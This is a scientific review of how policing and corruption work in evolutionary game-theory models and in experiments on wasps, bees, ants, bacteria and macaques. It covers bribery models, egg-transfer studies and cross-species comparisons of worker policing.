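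With p = 4 and q = 3, a population of honest punishers is now stable. Each earns 2, while a cooperator who entered would earn 1.99, a corrupt punisher 1 and a defector 0. The population is stable whenever p and q are both above 2, the amount a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates. Corrupt punishers can still be punished less than ordinary defectors, as long as they lose more than they gain.

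However, the corrupt mixture is also stable at these values, with an average payoff of about 0.56. The small payment makes honesty possible, but removing existing corruption requires q + c to exceed p, as it would if q rose from 3 to 4. In simulations that started with nearly everyone corrupt, up to 80% of runs ended in honest punishment. This was most likely when both punishments were severe and about equal. Punishing corruption much more harshly than ordinary defection worked less well. Populations that started with nearly everyone cooperating, and almost no punishers, always ended in defection or corruption.

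In this example, an honest punisher does better than a cooperator who never punishes only while fewer than about 5% of the population defects, because it gains 0.01 over the cooperator in most meetings but loses 0.2 whenever it has to punish. The model lets defectors die out completely, but if mistakes or newcomers kept them above that level, punishers would lose ground to cooperators.

Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin also considered cooperators who refuse to pay the punishers, which brings back the second-order free-rider problem. While nobody defects, these cooperators do as well as honest punishers, so they can become common by chance alone. Once nobody pays, the model reverts to the original corruption game.

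### When bribery weakens a strong authority

In the corruption game, enforcers themselves defect. Enforcers can also sell exemptions to others, and models of bribery usually represent this with a public goods game. In a typical version, each of five players can contribute 1 to a common fund, which is tripled and shared equally among all five. A contributor gets back only 0.6 of its own contribution, so each player gains 0.4 by contributing nothing, although everyone would be better off if all contributed.

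*Corruption drives the emergence of civil society* (Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues, 2014) compares two ways of punishing those who don't contribute. Peer punishers fine free riders directly, at a cost to themselves. Pool punishers pay a central authority to do the fining. The authority also fines anyone who doesn't help fund it, including cooperators and peer punishers, which solves the second-order free-rider problem. In an earlier model by Sigmund and colleagues, pool punishers took over for this reason.

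Abdallah and colleagues added "corruptors", who contribute nothing to the fund and avoid the authority's fines by paying it a bribe smaller than an honest player's contributions. They calculated how often each strategy would occur in the long run among 100 players. Loners, another strategy in the model, stay out of the game and take a small fixed payoff.

| Strategy | Weak authority | Strong authority | Strong authority that permits peer punishment |
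| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer punishers | 93% | 10% | Under 1% |
| Pool punishers | 1% | 35% | 1% |
| Hybrid punishers | Not available | Not available | 96% |
| Corruptors | 1% | 19% | 1% |
| Loners | 2% | 20% | 1% |
| Defectors | 2% | 11% | Under 1% |
| Cooperators | 1% | 3% | Under 1% |

About 95% of players contribute to the common fund under a weak authority, but fewer than half do under a strong one. If there are no corruptors, heavier fines only help pool punishers take over sooner, but when corruptors are present, heavier fines drive out the peer punishers, because the authority fines them for not funding it. Only peer punishers can punish someone who has paid a bribe, so once they are gone, corruptors, defectors and loners spread.

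The hybrid punishers in the last column pay the authority, so it leaves them alone, and they also punish free riders themselves. They pay for both, yet they make up 96% of the population even when the authority is strong. Abdallah and colleagues compare them to citizens who pay taxes and also sit on juries or bring lawsuits. So the harm in the second column comes from an authority that is open to bribes and also suppresses everyone else who punishes. A strong authority that tolerates other enforcers does not cause it.

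Hybrid punishers are vulnerable when there is nobody left to punish, because a player who pays the authority but does no punishing then earns just as much as they do. Such players can become common by chance, and corruptors then return. Abdallah and colleagues also concede that the central authority adds little in their model, since cooperation is about as high and as stable with peer punishment alone. They suggest that real institutions have advantages the model omits, such as combining many people's judgements about whom to punish.

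### When bribes pay for enforcement

Liu, Chen and Szolnoki (2019) seem to contradict this in *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers*. They found that corruption can stabilise cooperation in a model where defectors offer bribes only some of the time and punishers accept only some of them.

The model has only three strategies: cooperators, defectors and pool punishers. Punishers contribute to the common fund like cooperators, pay a further fee G for the punishing and keep any bribes. Let m be the chance that a defector offers a bribe and the punisher accepts it, and let b be what the bribe is worth to the punisher. In each game, a punisher then earns

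m × b × (number of defectors in its group) − G

more than a cooperator would. If m is zero, punishers always earn less than cooperators, who benefit from the punishing without paying for it. The punishers die out and defectors take over. Bribes can prevent this because they are the only income that punishers receive for their work.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, G is 0.5, the fine is 0.5, punishers accept 80% of bribes and all defectors are willing to pay. Solving their equations for these values gives a stable population of about 56% punishers, 25% cooperators and 20% defectors. If punishers accept every bribe, the cooperators disappear, leaving about 80% punishers and 20% defectors. A bribe costs a defector only 0.1, so even among four punishers who all accept, it loses 0.4, exactly what it saves by not contributing. Cooperators therefore depend on punishers sometimes refusing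 bribes.

This stable mixture relies on an odd assumption. The bribe that costs the defector 0.1 is worth b = 0.8 to the punisher. Liu and colleagues show that all three strategies can coexist stably only if

m × b > (1 − m) × fine + m × (what the defector pays).

The left side is what a punisher expects to receive from a defector, and the right side is what the defector expects to lose. If a bribe is worth as much to the punisher as the defector pays, the inequality can never hold. At best, the population then cycles. Defectors spread among cooperators, punishers multiply by taking the defectors' bribes, and once defectors become scarce, cooperators gain because they don't incur G. If bribes are worth too little, defectors take over permanently.

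The two bribery models differ mainly in how they reward enforcers. In the model by Abdallah and colleagues, pool punishers have a reason to fund the authority even when nobody offers bribes, because the authority fines anyone who doesn't fund it. Bribes go to the authority and only weaken its fines. In the model by Liu and colleagues, cooperators who don't fund punishment are not fined, and bribes go to the punishers themselves. This model also has no peer punishers, so bribery cannot do damage by driving them out. Its result shows that enforcers need some income, but gives no reason to prefer bribes to a fee or a salary.

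They also cite contrary experimental evidence. When Muthukrishna and colleagues let players bribe leaders in a public goods game, contributions fell significantly, and they fell further when the leaders had more power. This result better fits the model by Abdallah and colleagues, at least in its prediction that strengthening a corruptible authority can backfire.

### When the honest stop checking

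An enforcer with an honest income may still take bribes if nobody is watching. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models enforcers as umpires, who form a separate population from the players. Two players each pay an umpire 0.2 and then decide whether to help one another. An honest umpire fines anyone who doesn't help, while a corrupt one takes a bribe of 0.2 instead. A player can pay 0.1 to find out in advance whether the umpire is honest, and then decide whether to play.

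When all umpires are corrupt, the players settle at 75% cooperators who check and 25% defectors who don't. An honest umpire who appears at this point keeps every pair and earns 0.4 from each. A corrupt umpire loses every pair that includes a cooperator. It earns 0.8 only from the one pair in 16 that consists of two defectors, an average of 0.05 per pair. Honest umpires therefore take over, even though they give up the bribes.

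Because the umpires are then honest, players gain nothing by giving up 0.1 to check, and those who don't check take over. Corrupt umpires then start to gain from the occasional defector who does check and seeks them out. Bribery spreads, cooperation collapses and the cycle starts again. In one set of simulations, honest umpires outnumbered corrupt ones by about two to one over time. In larger populations, or when checking reduced payoffs more, the cycles could settle into a steady level of corruption. Lee and colleagues found similar cycles with a single umpire who always chose whatever gave the highest immediate payoff.

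With these fees and bribes, honesty returns only if checking costs less than about 0.28. Checking that cheap ends each outbreak of corruption but doesn't prevent the next one, because players stop paying for it when they expect to learn nothing from it.

### How small differences concentrate policing

All these models assume that some players are enforcers without asking who is likely to take on the role. Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, addressed this by giving the individuals in his policing equation different amounts of resources. If an individual has α more than the average, and policing costs c per unit, its investment in policing is

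average policing + α/c.

When c is small, a slight surplus supports a lot of policing. In Frank's example, c is 0.1, and half of each group has 7.5% more resources than the average while the other half has 7.5% less. The stronger half polices 0.075/0.1 = 0.75 units more than the average, which is twice the average. The weaker half polices 0.75 units less, which is none. All members compete equally hard and end up with the same fitness, because the stronger half puts its entire surplus into policing.

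Frank's model shows that policing can become concentrated in the strongest members of a group even when they are barely stronger than the rest, but it doesn't show that this is safe. The strong in his model cannot exempt themselves from policing or use it to take a larger share. Frank also assumes that differences in resources are not inherited, and he has no formal proof for cases where those differences are large. The corruption game suggests what could go wrong if the strong could also escape punishment, but no player in that game starts out stronger than the others.

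*Hypocrisy and Corruption* (2018) models powerful individuals who can more easily punish others and escape punishment themselves. When power was very unequal, a powerful, selfish minority kept everyone else altruistic, whereas altruists punished collectively when power was more equal. The finding that a selfish minority can sustain altruism conflicts with the corruption game, in which too much leniency towards enforcers eliminates the cooperators. One likely reason is that anyone in the corruption game can become a corrupt punisher, so profitable corruption spreads until nobody is left to exploit, while a limit on how many individuals can be powerful protects the rest.

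Unequal power can also harm cooperation that doesn't depend on enforcers. Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, modelled players who cooperate because they expect to meet again, and found that cooperation declined as power became more unequal.

### Conditions that recur across the models

Enforcers in all of these models need a benefit that offsets what they lose by enforcing. In Frank's model, the benefit comes from a more productive group. In the others, it comes from exploiting cooperators, lighter punishment, small payments, fees or bribes. Whether corruption appears useful depends largely on which of these benefits the modeller includes. Corruption helps cooperation when enforcers would otherwise have too little reason to enforce, as in the original corruption game and the model by Liu and colleagues, but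 it mostly hinders cooperation when they have another source of income.

Cooperators also do badly whenever corrupt enforcers lose too little by cheating, unless something limits the number of enforcers. The loss is imposed by other enforcers in the corruption game, by peer punishers in the model by Abdallah and colleagues, and by customers who leave in the model by Lee and colleagues. Giving enforcers more power has much less consistent effects, partly because "power" can mean heavier fines, lighter punishment for enforcers, or more resources.

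The most worrying pattern is that successful enforcement weakens the behaviour that supports it. When nobody defects, cooperators can stop paying the police, hybrid punishers can give way to players who only pay the authority, and customers can stop checking the umpires. The first two changes don't affect a player's payoff, so they depend on chance. Customers save money by not checking, so selection drives the third. A small reward for continuing to check might prevent that decline, but none of these models includes a reward for checking enforcers who turn out to be honest.

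## Experiments on policing in insects, bacteria and monkeys

In the models, a worker can gain from eating another worker's egg because her colony then rears closer relatives, because it becomes more productive, or because she can lay her own egg in the empty cell. Because the egg disappears in every case, researchers have to find out which eggs workers remove, and whether the workers who remove them also lay, to tell these explanations apart.

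### Moving eggs between colonies

Ratnieks and Visscher demonstrated worker policing in honeybees in 1989 by transferring eggs, and most later demonstrations use the same design. Researchers take worker-laid eggs from a colony without a queen, where workers lay freely, and put them in a colony that has one. They also put queen-laid eggs in that colony and compare how many of each kind survive.

In *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant*, Moore and Liebig (2010) tested egg survival in 15 colonies of the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*. When the colonies had more than 1,000 workers, a median of 100% of their own queen's eggs survived for 24 hours. The median was 60% for eggs from another colony's queen and zero for worker-laid eggs.

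The 60% figure shows a weakness of the design, since ants may destroy an egg partly because it is foreign. Handling can also affect the result. *Reproductive Conflict in Bumblebees and the Evolution of Worker Policing* (Zanette, Miller and colleagues, 2012) describes experiments in which researchers removed a colony's own egg cells (small wax chambers that each hold several eggs), took out the eggs and put everything back. The bees destroyed 9 of these 27 cells within 20 hours. Transfer experiments are therefore good evidence that workers treat two kinds of egg differently, but a poor guide to how many eggs they would normally eat.

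### How workers recognise an egg

Zanette and colleagues also swapped eggs between cells that queens had built and cells that workers had built, then placed them in unrelated colonies.

| Who built the egg cell | Who laid the eggs | Egg cells destroyed within 20 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queen | Queen | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Queen | Workers | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Workers | Queen | 16 of 24 (67%) |
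| Workers | Workers | 24 of 24 (100%) |

The bees destroyed every cell that had neither a queen's egg nor a queen's wax, but spared some of the cells that had at least one of them. The first three rows do not differ significantly. Zanette and colleagues infer that queens leave a chemical on both their eggs and their wax. Queens and workers mostly seal the cells they lay in, so in an undisturbed nest a worker's egg and the wax around it usually both lack the chemical.

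In the carpenter ant, queen-laid eggs are marked by a set of hydrocarbons on their surface. When earlier experimenters coated worker-laid eggs with hydrocarbons from a queen, ants destroyed fewer of them. But a young queen who lays few eggs produces little of this mark, and Moore and Liebig found her eggs chemically indistinguishable from those of workers.

Workers in young colonies do not police. When Moore and Liebig tested colonies of 60 to 80 workers, a median of 90% of worker-laid eggs survived. Relatedness cannot explain why policing starts as a colony grows, because the colony has the same queen, mated to the same male, throughout its growth. Workers in the small colonies could detect other chemical differences, since they attacked ants from other small colonies in all 15 trials.

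Moore and Liebig suggest two explanations, which could both be true. The first is that workers in a young colony may have no reason to lay, because they gain far more by helping it survive to maturity. Those the researchers examined had undeveloped ovaries. The second is that workers who policed without a reliable mark would risk eating their own queen's eggs. This implies that enforcers may do best to tolerate cheating when they cannot distinguish it from legitimate behaviour. The experiment does not separate the two explanations, because colony size changes both the benefit of laying and the chemistry of the eggs.

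### Whether workers only remove dead eggs

In 2004, Pirk and colleagues reported that worker-laid honeybee eggs were less likely to hatch than queen-laid ones, and proposed that policing might be workers clearing out dead eggs rather than a response to conflict. Beekman and Oldroyd replied a year later that honeybees do not remove dead eggs laid by a queen, though they should if hygiene were the reason.

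Helanterä, Tofilski and colleagues (2006), in *Worker policing in the common wasp Vespula vulgaris*, compared how often queen-laid and worker-laid eggs hatch in a wasp whose workers police very effectively. They collected newly laid eggs from ten colonies with a queen and ten without, kept them in an incubator and counted how many had hatched after five days. The person counting did not know which eggs were queen-laid. They found that 827 of 1,006 queen-laid eggs hatched (82%), compared with 727 of 1,071 worker-laid eggs (68%).

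Worker-laid eggs were therefore less viable, but the question is whether the gap is large enough to explain why colonies with a queen rear almost no workers' sons. Helanterä and colleagues worked out how many such sons there should be if workers removed only dead eggs:

- An average colony has 2,042 workers, of whom about 1% have active ovaries. Each of these lays about 1.06 eggs a day, or roughly 22 between them.
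- The queen lays about 161 eggs a day, and half of them are male. All of the workers' eggs are male, so workers lay about 22% of the male eggs.
- After allowing for the difference in hatching, workers' sons should make up 18.6% of adult males.

An earlier genetic survey found no workers' sons among 171 males, whereas this calculation predicts about 32. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range of 9% to 30%, and the laying rate comes from 53 workers in five small queenless groups. But even the bottom of the range predicts about 16 workers' sons. The true gap in hatching may also be smaller than measured, because fungus killed many of the worker-laid eggs. It grew on nine of the ten combs from queenless colonies, where workers probably clean less, and on only three of the other ten.

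Poor hatching cannot explain why so few wasp workers lay eggs. According to Helanterä and colleagues, models predict that common wasp workers should give up laying only if their eggs survive less than 10% as well as the queen's. Based on hatching alone, workers' eggs survive about 83% as well (68/82).

In bumblebees, Zanette and colleagues found that 58% of workers' male eggs hatched, compared with 61% of queens', a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the hygiene explanation fails in both insects, and workers must be destroying many eggs that would have become healthy males. That leaves kinship, productivity and selfish policing as possible explanations.

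### Who eats the eggs

Transfer experiments rarely record which individuals do the policing. In *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005) instead filmed eight tree wasp colonies of 37 to 184 workers with a small night-vision camera, without using transfers. They cleared the eggs from part of each nest, then followed newly laid eggs for up to 16 hours.

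Tree wasp workers laid about half of the male eggs. Within 16 hours, the wasps had removed 215 of 237 worker-laid eggs (91%) but only 9 of 222 queen-laid eggs (4%). Half of the worker-laid eggs were gone within 40 minutes. These removals are consistent with genetic evidence that only about 10% of adult male tree wasps are workers' sons.

Tree wasp queens did 49% of the egg-eating averaged across colonies, but 30% when all the eggs are pooled. The pooled figure is lower because workers did most of the egg-eating in the colonies where workers laid the most eggs. Kinship explains the queen's policing but not the workers', because tree wasp queens usually mate with only one male, and in that case kinship alone favours workers leaving each other's eggs in place.

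Wenseleers and colleagues suggested that these workers may be competing for places to lay, since tree wasp nests have few vacant cells. They called this "corrupt worker policing" and presented it as a hypothesis that needed testing. Selfish police would still have a reason to spare the queen's eggs, because many become females and killing a sister would be a large loss.

Direct evidence of corruption was limited. Wasps also police by grabbing a worker while she is laying and trying to sting her or push her off the cell. Other workers did this in 54 of 299 attempts to lay and stopped 43 of those 54. In five cases, the attacker had herself laid an egg shortly before. Four of the five came from a single colony, which may not have been typical, since its workers laid 115 eggs and its queen only 7. The researchers did not know whether most attackers laid eggs, and they did not report whether the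 workers who ate eggs also laid them.

Policing in ants can be done by workers that lay eggs or by workers that do not. Livesey (2023), in *Dominance and Policing in Social Insects*, a doctoral thesis at the University of East Anglia, cites work by D'Ettorre and colleagues on *Pachycondyla inversa*, in which non-laying workers do the policing. Colonies of this ant can have several queens. In *Temnothorax unifasciatus*, whose colonies have one queen mated to one male, Stroeymeyt and colleagues found policing by workers that do lay. A non-laying worker cannot be making room for her own eggs at the time she polices, but she might start to lay later. This possibility has been the main difficulty in interpreting the bumblebee experiments.

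### What bumblebee workers gain by policing

The buff-tailed bumblebee, *Bombus terrestris*, is a good species for studying selfish policing. Its queens mate once, so kinship works against policing, as it does in the tree wasp. Workers begin to lay only partway through the colony's single season, usually after the queen has switched to male eggs. Zanette and colleagues found that workers laid 69% of all eggs from then on, but only about 7% of the workers' eggs escaped being eaten. Queens ate 49% of the eggs that disappeared, workers who had been seen laying ate 28%, and other workers ate 23%.

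Zanette and colleagues then dissected some of the workers. Of the 22 that had eaten eggs, 17 had active ovaries, compared with 36 of the 96 that had not eaten any. The researchers concluded that policing in this species almost certainly began as competition between laying workers. But the other five egg-eaters had inactive ovaries, and selfishness explains their behaviour only if they were preparing to lay later.

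Workers who never lay might instead police to keep the colony productive, which Livesey calls the public goods hypothesis. Livesey tested it against the selfish hypothesis by removing the queen. Every new egg is then a worker's, and a non-laying worker is equally related to all of them. She should stop policing if she did it to favour the queen's brood, or start laying if she did it because she hoped to reproduce.

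Livesey marked workers individually and watched 11 colonies for about a month before and a month after removing their queens. Before the removal, 25 workers ate worker-laid eggs but were not seen laying any, and 24 of them lived long enough to be followed. After the removal, 14 of the 24 started laying, as the selfish hypothesis predicts. The other ten neither laid nor ate eggs, as the public goods hypothesis predicts. Livesey concluded that the result partly supports both hypotheses.

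The evidence for the selfish hypothesis looks stronger than an even split would suggest, because eating eggs was a good sign that a worker would soon lay. After the queen's removal, 58% of the 24 police that had eaten eggs but not laid any began laying, compared with 22% of the 617 workers that had done neither.

The ten workers who fit the public goods hypothesis are weaker evidence, because they appeared to do nothing and the observer may have missed something. The 25 non-laying police were seen eating eggs only 27 times, about once each. After the queen's removal, each colony was observed for about 30 hours in a month, and the cameras covered only part of the nest. A worker who rarely ate or laid eggs could easily have appeared to do neither. Livesey thinks these workers were unlikely to be secret layers, because their ovaries were less developed than those of the workers who started laying.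 However, about two in ten had active ovaries, and another four in ten had ovaries shrinking after earlier development.

Other results from the same colonies also fit selfish policing better:

- Workers who both laid and ate eggs became more active police after the queen had gone. On average, they ate eggs 0.14 times an hour, up from 0.06, although there was no longer any queen's brood to protect.
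- Workers who laid more eggs also tended to eat more, though the correlation was weak (0.3).
- Workers showed no clear preference for eating other workers' eggs over the queen's. Worker-laid eggs disappeared faster overall, but only because the queen ate them as well and left her own alone.

The last result conflicts with the findings of Zanette and colleagues, who saw workers eat only worker-laid eggs. They filmed queens laying only 13 times, compared with 45 in Livesey's films, so they had less chance of seeing workers eat a queen's egg. If the later result holds up, it is a serious problem for the public goods hypothesis, because a worker who polices to favour the queen's sons should at least spare the queen's eggs.

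The benefit to the colony is also uncertain. Zanette et al. and Livesey both cite a 2003 experiment by Lopez-Vaamonde et al., which found that egg-laying by bumblebee workers did the colony little or no harm. Workers also kept laying despite policing, accounting for 88% of the egg-laying events Livesey observed before the queen was removed.

Policing might instead have begun as a defence against outsiders. Bumblebee workers sometimes enter other colonies and lay eggs there, and a colony that rears their sons wastes food on another colony's offspring. In *Policing is more effective against eggs of non-natal versus natal workers*, Holland, Zanette and colleagues put 119 artificial egg cells into ten colonies. Some cells held eggs from the colony's own workers, which the researchers had moved to separate boxes to lay, and others held eggs from another colony's workers.

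The bees ate most of the eggs laid by outsiders and by the colony's own workers, even in colonies whose own workers had not yet begun to lay. In those young colonies, 15% of outsiders' eggs survived for 20 hours, compared with 24% of eggs from the colony's own workers. The difference makes sense as a defence, because at that stage any worker-laid egg would normally have come from an outsider. But outsiders make up only 1% to 3% of the workers in wild colonies, and Zanette and colleagues doubted that this was enough to explain why policing evolved. The experiment measured the combined effect of queens and workers, so it does not show which of them responded to outsiders.

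### When policing no longer helps the colony

Honeybee workers normally stop policing if their queen dies and they fail to replace her. Many of them then lay eggs, and the colony rears a last batch of males, its only remaining chance to reproduce, before it dies out. In *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, Châline, Martin and Ratnieks describe a colony whose workers continued to police although 12.6% of them had active ovaries and many eggs were being laid.

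This was a single colony that behaved unusually, but it shows that bees can keep policing after it has stopped serving the colony. Policing spread because of its average effect over many generations of colonies, most of which had a queen, so workers will not necessarily adjust when circumstances change. Workers more commonly respond by ceasing to police, which suggests that selection has usually favoured this adjustment.

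### Policing in bacteria

Bacteria reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch policing evolve. When cells of the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starve, they gather into mounds, where some become hardy spores. Some mutants cheat by making more than their share of the spores when mixed with cooperators. Manhes and Velicer (2011), in *Experimental evolution of selfish policing in social bacteria*, let cooperators evolve while repeatedly exposing them to a cheat that could not evolve in response. The cooperators became much better at competing with the cheat, in some cases by suppressing it.

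Manhes and Velicer call this policing selfish because the bacteria that do it benefit directly, not because they cheat, as a laying worker does when she eats her rivals' eggs. The experiment is unusually informative about why policing spreads, because the researchers controlled the conditions under which it evolved and could compare the police with their ancestors.

In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, cooperators secrete enzymes that digest protein outside the cell, and cheats live off the products without making the enzymes. In *Quorum sensing and policing of Pseudomonas aeruginosa social cheaters*, Wang and colleagues (2015) compared normal cooperators with mutants that could not make cyanide. They found that making the poison burdens the cooperators but restrains the cheats.

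Cooperators tolerate cyanide better than cheats do, because the cheats have lost a genetic switch that protects against it. The same switch helps to control the production of both the digestive enzymes and cyanide. The poison reaches every cell nearby and does most harm to those that have stopped cooperating, so no cell has to identify a cheat. A cooperator that began cheating through this mutation would lose some of its own protection, so it could not exempt itself that way.

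### Removing the police from a group of monkeys

Among pigtailed macaques, a few high-ranking males police the group by stepping into other monkeys' fights. They suppress conflict in general rather than selfish reproduction. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates*, Flack and colleagues (2006) temporarily removed some of these males from a large captive group and recorded how the others behaved without them.

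The remaining monkeys had fewer and less varied partners for grooming and play, and the group became less connected. So policing affected many relationships that did not involve the policing males. Their presence apparently made it safer for other monkeys to approach one another, a benefit that would not show up in a count of the fights they broke up.

This kind of removal experiment measures what the group loses without its police, but not what the police gain from policing. The males might benefit from living in a calmer group, or policing might help them keep their rank. Removing a policing male also usually means removing a dominant one, so some of the change could be due to the loss of powerful individuals rather than the loss of policing.

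## Comparisons of policing across insect species

Policing is nearly perfect in some insect species and weak in others. Experiments on single species cannot explain this variation, but comparative studies use it to test hypotheses about policing. If policing discourages workers from laying eggs, fewer workers should lay in species whose police destroy more of the workers' eggs. If workers police to favour closer kin, they should police more often in species whose queens mate with several males.

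### Correcting for shared ancestry

Closely related species resemble one another partly because they inherited the same traits. In several honeybee species, for example, queens mate with many males and workers police one another. If these species inherited both traits from one ancestor, they represent a single evolutionary event, and counting each species separately would overstate the evidence for a link between multiple mating and policing.

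The usual remedy is to analyse differences between related species rather than the species themselves. The red wasp, *Vespula rufa*, belongs to the same genus as the common wasp and the German wasp, but *A test of worker policing theory in an advanced eusocial wasp* (Wenseleers and colleagues, 2005) found that its queens mate with fewer males and its workers have more sons. Policing in the red wasp is about 28 percentage points less effective than in the other two species, and the share of workers with active ovaries is about 8 percentage points higher. Traits that all three species still share from their common ancestor cannot explain these differences.

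Biologists calculate such differences across the whole family tree, including between larger groups such as honeybees and wasps. They then check whether the two traits tend to change together. Ten species provide nine of these comparisons.

### Effective policing and how many workers lay

*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) compared the honeybee with nine species of wasp, all of which have one queen per colony. These were the only species with data on relatedness, policing and the share of workers that lay eggs.

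Wenseleers and Ratnieks used the same measure of effectiveness, P, as Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks. For some species, they took the relative survival of worker-laid eggs from trials that followed individual eggs. In honeybee trials, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs survived for 24 hours (0.67%), compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%), so P is 98.5%. For other species, they compared the share of workers' sons among male eggs with the share among adult males. In the Asian paper wasp *Polistes chinensis*, workers lay about 64% of the male eggs and are the mothers of about 51% of the adult males, so P is only 41%. For the four species with both kinds of data, they averaged the two estimates, which agreed closely except in the red wasp, where they were 67% and 78%.

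Researchers estimated how many workers lay eggs by dissecting workers and counting those with a developing egg at least half the size of a mature one.

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Egg-laying workers, with a queen | Egg-laying workers, without a queen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 32% |
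| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 30% |
| Red wasp | 0.58 | 72% | 9.2% | 20% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87% | 12% | 12% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Tree wasp | 0.68 | 92% | 9.3% | 14% |
| Median wasp | 0.71 | 93% | 5.7% | 11% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |

In colonies with a queen, a smaller share of workers lay eggs in species where policing is more effective. The correlation is −0.94, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and it remains strong after correction for shared ancestry (p = 0.000006). The pattern doesn't depend on the species at the two extremes, the honeybee and *Polistes chinensis*. Fewer than 3% of workers lay eggs in all four species where policing is at least 98% effective, compared with more than 5% in each of the other six.

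More workers lay eggs in species where workers are more closely related (a correlation of 0.82), which is the opposite of what we would expect if workers held back voluntarily to help their kin. Wenseleers and Ratnieks explain this by the link between low relatedness and stricter policing. That link is the weakest of their results (a correlation of −0.60), and it is statistically significant only because they tested for a relationship in the predicted direction alone.

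The queenless colonies support their explanation. Policing normally stops when a colony loses its queen, and the effect of relatedness then reverses, with fewer workers laying where relatedness is higher (−0.79). Relatedness encourages restraint, but policing hides this effect while the queen is alive. Relatedness predicts this trend better than it predicts the actual share of workers that lay. The simple model described earlier, in which a share 1 − r of workers lay in a queenless colony, gives 25% for *Polistes chinensis*, close to the observed 26%. For the honeybee it gives 70%, about twice the observed figure, and its predictions for the other eight species are also well above the observed figures.

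The last two columns of the table also suggest that moderately good policing deters few workers. Honeybee workers are about 500 times as likely to lay eggs after losing their queen, while German and common wasp workers are 20 to 30 times as likely. In Norwegian wasps, the share of workers that lay hardly changes, although policing is 94% effective at destroying worker-laid eggs. This fits the prediction by Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks that laying should drop steeply only when policing is almost complete.

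Nine of the ten species are wasps from a single family, so the result may not hold for ants or most bees. A queen's death may also change more than policing, since queens can suppress egg-laying by workers through aggression or chemical signals. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that effective policing makes workers act selfishly less often, as well as stopping them from succeeding when they do.

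A female bee larva can become either a queen or a worker. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008) reports a model in which about 56% of female honeybee larvae would become queens if they controlled their own development. Only about 0.01% do, because adult workers control their food. In *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees, queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical closed cells, so adults cannot control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% of female *Melipona* larvae become queens, about what the model predicts when queens mate once. A colony needs only one or two new queens a year, and workers kill the surplus queens, which can neither work nor found colonies alone.

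### Closer kin or a more productive colony

Biologists still disagree about why workers police. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared the relatedness hypothesis, that workers police to favour closer kin, with the efficiency hypothesis, that they police to keep the colony productive. Egg-laying workers do less work, and they may also produce more male brood than the colony can rear or mistakenly replace a queen's female egg with a male egg of their own.

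Only the relatedness hypothesis predicts that the number of mates a queen has had should affect whether she or the workers produce the colony's males. Hammond and Keller tested this in 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps), using only genetic evidence of parentage and only colonies with queens. For each species, they calculated the difference between workers' relatedness to other workers' sons and to the queen's sons. They then tested whether this difference predicted the share of males that were workers' sons, correcting for shared ancestry among the species.

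Relatedness did not predict what share of the males workers produced. The trend ran slightly opposite to the prediction and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Kinship favoured workers' sons in 43 of the species, yet workers produced fewer than 10% of the males in 30 of those. Colony size made no clear difference either. Hammond and Keller concluded that relatedness alone could not explain who produces the males, and that the harm done by laying workers was probably the main reason species differ.

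They found the same problem within species. In seven of the 50 species, colonies differ in how many queens they have or how many males each queen mates with, so relatedness favours policing in some colonies but not in others. Only the Saxon wasp fitted the relatedness hypothesis, and four ant species contradicted it. Workers in three of those ant species adjust the sex ratio of the brood to relatedness within the colony, so they can apparently detect relatedness.

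Even the evidence from the Saxon wasp is now in doubt. An earlier study by Foster and Ratnieks found that its workers police only when their queen has mated with several males, but the study used few colonies and did not control for how far each colony had progressed through the season. *Colony stage and not facultative policing explains pattern of worker reproduction* reports that in a Danish population, relatedness among workers did not correlate with the share of males that were workers' sons.

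The evidence that efficiency explains policing is weaker than the evidence that relatedness alone does not. Hammond and Keller did not measure how much laying workers reduce productivity in different species, so they inferred the importance of efficiency largely from the failure of relatedness as an explanation. Relatedness could also fail as an explanation if workers police for other reasons. In *The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing* (2001), Foster and Ratnieks considered policing that shifts the colony towards rearing more females, and laying workers may police to make room for their own eggs. Hammond and Keller also studied who produced the males rather than who policed. A colony may have few workers' sons because other workers eat the workers' eggs, because the queen eats them, or because few workers lay.

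Their test also had limited power. Kinship favoured workers' sons in all but seven species, and some of those seven are close relatives. When Hammond and Keller divided species by whether kinship favoured workers' sons or the queen's, the correction for ancestry left only three independent comparisons. Their main analysis had more data because it used the size of the difference in relatedness, and they estimated that it had at least a 75% chance of detecting a large effect. A smaller effect would have been harder to detect. A summary for general readers in the same journal, *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004), went too far in concluding that policing "does not depend on relatedness". Hammond and Keller wrote that kinship and efficiency might still act together.

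### The larger comparison

In 2006, the year of their ten-species study, Wenseleers and Ratnieks published a reply in *The American Naturalist* that used over 100 species. They examined policing itself as well as the parentage of males. As Ratnieks and Wenseleers later summarised the results:

- Across 48 species, worker policing was more frequent where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Policing by queens showed the reverse pattern.
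- Across 90 species, workers' sons made up an average of 0.14% of adult males where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they were more closely related to other workers' sons.

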